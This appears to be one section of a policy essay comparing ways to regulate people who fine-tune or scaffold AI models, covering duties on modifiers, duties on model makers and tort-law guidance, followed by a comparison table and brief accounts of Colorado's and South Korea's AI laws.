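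### Bind the modifier, bind the maker, or wait?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) focuses on the people who modify models. It defines downstream developers to include anyone who fine-tunes another developer's model or adds a scaffold to it, which covers both the hobbyist and the security firm. The paper compares three options.

**Rules aimed at modifiers** could require them to test for new dangerous abilities, add safeguards, and report risks and incidents. Of the three options, only this one puts a specific new duty on whoever creates the gain in capability. It suits the security firm, which knows what its wrapper does and can test it on practice networks before selling it.

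The cost could be very high if the rule covered everyone. Williams and colleagues cite more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions of others. If only one in a hundred needed a $10,000 test, the bill would be about $90 million, mostly for models that pose no unusual danger. The cost would burden small firms most. Many modifiers who use a model through its maker's service also lack the access needed to find out why it misbehaves.

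Williams and colleagues would therefore limit any such duties to modifiers who can raise risk to an unacceptable level. It is hard to identify these modifiers without testing everyone. A rule could start from visible facts, such as how capable the original model is and whether the modifier advertises the new version for hacking or as free of safeguards. Unlike a rule triggered by test results, this would not reward people for avoiding tests, but it would miss modifiers who don't advertise their models this way.

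Criminal law can reach amateurs as well as businesses. Williams and colleagues mention a British bill to criminalise AI models that someone has optimised to produce child sexual abuse material. Such an offence needs no compute threshold, and it works because the material has no legitimate use. An offence of optimising a model for hacking would also catch security firms, unless it exempted authorised testing.

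Lawmakers could require model makers to add stronger safeguards and restrict some modifications. The maker of the security firm's model could demand proof that customers have permission to test a network. It could also screen fine-tuning data submitted through its own service. This approach puts the duty on companies that can afford it, and it can work before any harm occurs.

A duty on model makers has two weaknesses. Makers can't predict every modification, and if their safeguards fail, the regulator may have no power over the modifier. Makers worried about penalties may also become too restrictive, for example by banning all security testing, including testing by honest customers. For open-weight models, the duty applies almost entirely to the decision to publish the weights.

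**Lawmakers could rely on guidance and tort law**, which lets people sue for harm that someone wrongfully caused them. They could clarify how tort law applies to modifiers and publish voluntary advice. This is the cheapest option and leaves harmless projects alone. The threat of a lawsuit might persuade the security firm to vet its customers. It would do little to deter the hobbyist, whom victims might never identify and who probably couldn't pay them. Advice may help people who weaken a model's safeguards by accident, since they don't want to cause harm.

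Williams and colleagues recommend that governments start with guidance and duties on model makers, while watching what modifiers do and preparing narrower duties for them. In March 2025, they found verifiable examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is hard to prove that the modification was the cause. The espionage campaign later that year, which used a custom scaffold, is a fairly clear example of such harm. The spies would have ignored the narrower duties, but the campaign still strengthens the case for preparing them now.

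| Design | The hobbyist's fine-tune | The security firm's agent | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use rules with control points | Only if someone sells or hosts it | Yes, if hacking tools are on the list | Paperwork for many harmless uses |
| California and New York | Only through a large maker, before release | Only through the maker's own framework | Most modifiers are exempt |
| Company rules | Only through a large maker, before release | Through the maker's continuing duties | Small and foreign developers escape |
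| Duties on modifiers | Yes, but hard to enforce | Yes | Cost to small developers |
| Duties on makers | Only before release | Yes, if the maker can foresee or detect it | Makers may restrict too much |
| Guidance and tort law | Rarely | Mostly after harm | Too late for a catastrophe |

The entries for company rules and duties on makers assume that lawmakers would require monitoring and testing, though the proposals leave that open.

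### Two other mixtures: Colorado and South Korea

Colorado's 2024 AI law shows that a use-based rule doesn't have to depend on a system's declared purpose. The law as passed treated a system as high-risk if, when deployed, it made or substantially influenced an important decision in an area such as employment, housing or credit. The office agent that picked ten applicants from an inbox could have counted as high-risk even if its vendor had never mentioned recruitment.

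The law also treated people who deliberately modified a system as developers if the change created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. A $200 fine-tune on biased hiring decisions could have met that test, since the law set no compute threshold. But the law was about discrimination, so it would not normally have covered the hobbyist's model or the security firm's agent. Businesses also worried about its breadth, and legislators have revisited it more than once since 2024, so it is more useful here as an example of how to design a rule than as a guide to current duties.

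South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, combines a list of uses with a threshold for training compute. "High-impact" AI includes systems for areas such as healthcare, energy, hiring and loans. Separate safety duties apply to systems whose cumulative training compute reaches 10^26 operations, a level set by decree. The list would cover the recruitment firm's ranking tool however small its model was. The security firm's agent could still fall outside both the list and the safety duties if it used a model below the threshold and the firm's customers worked outside the listed areas.
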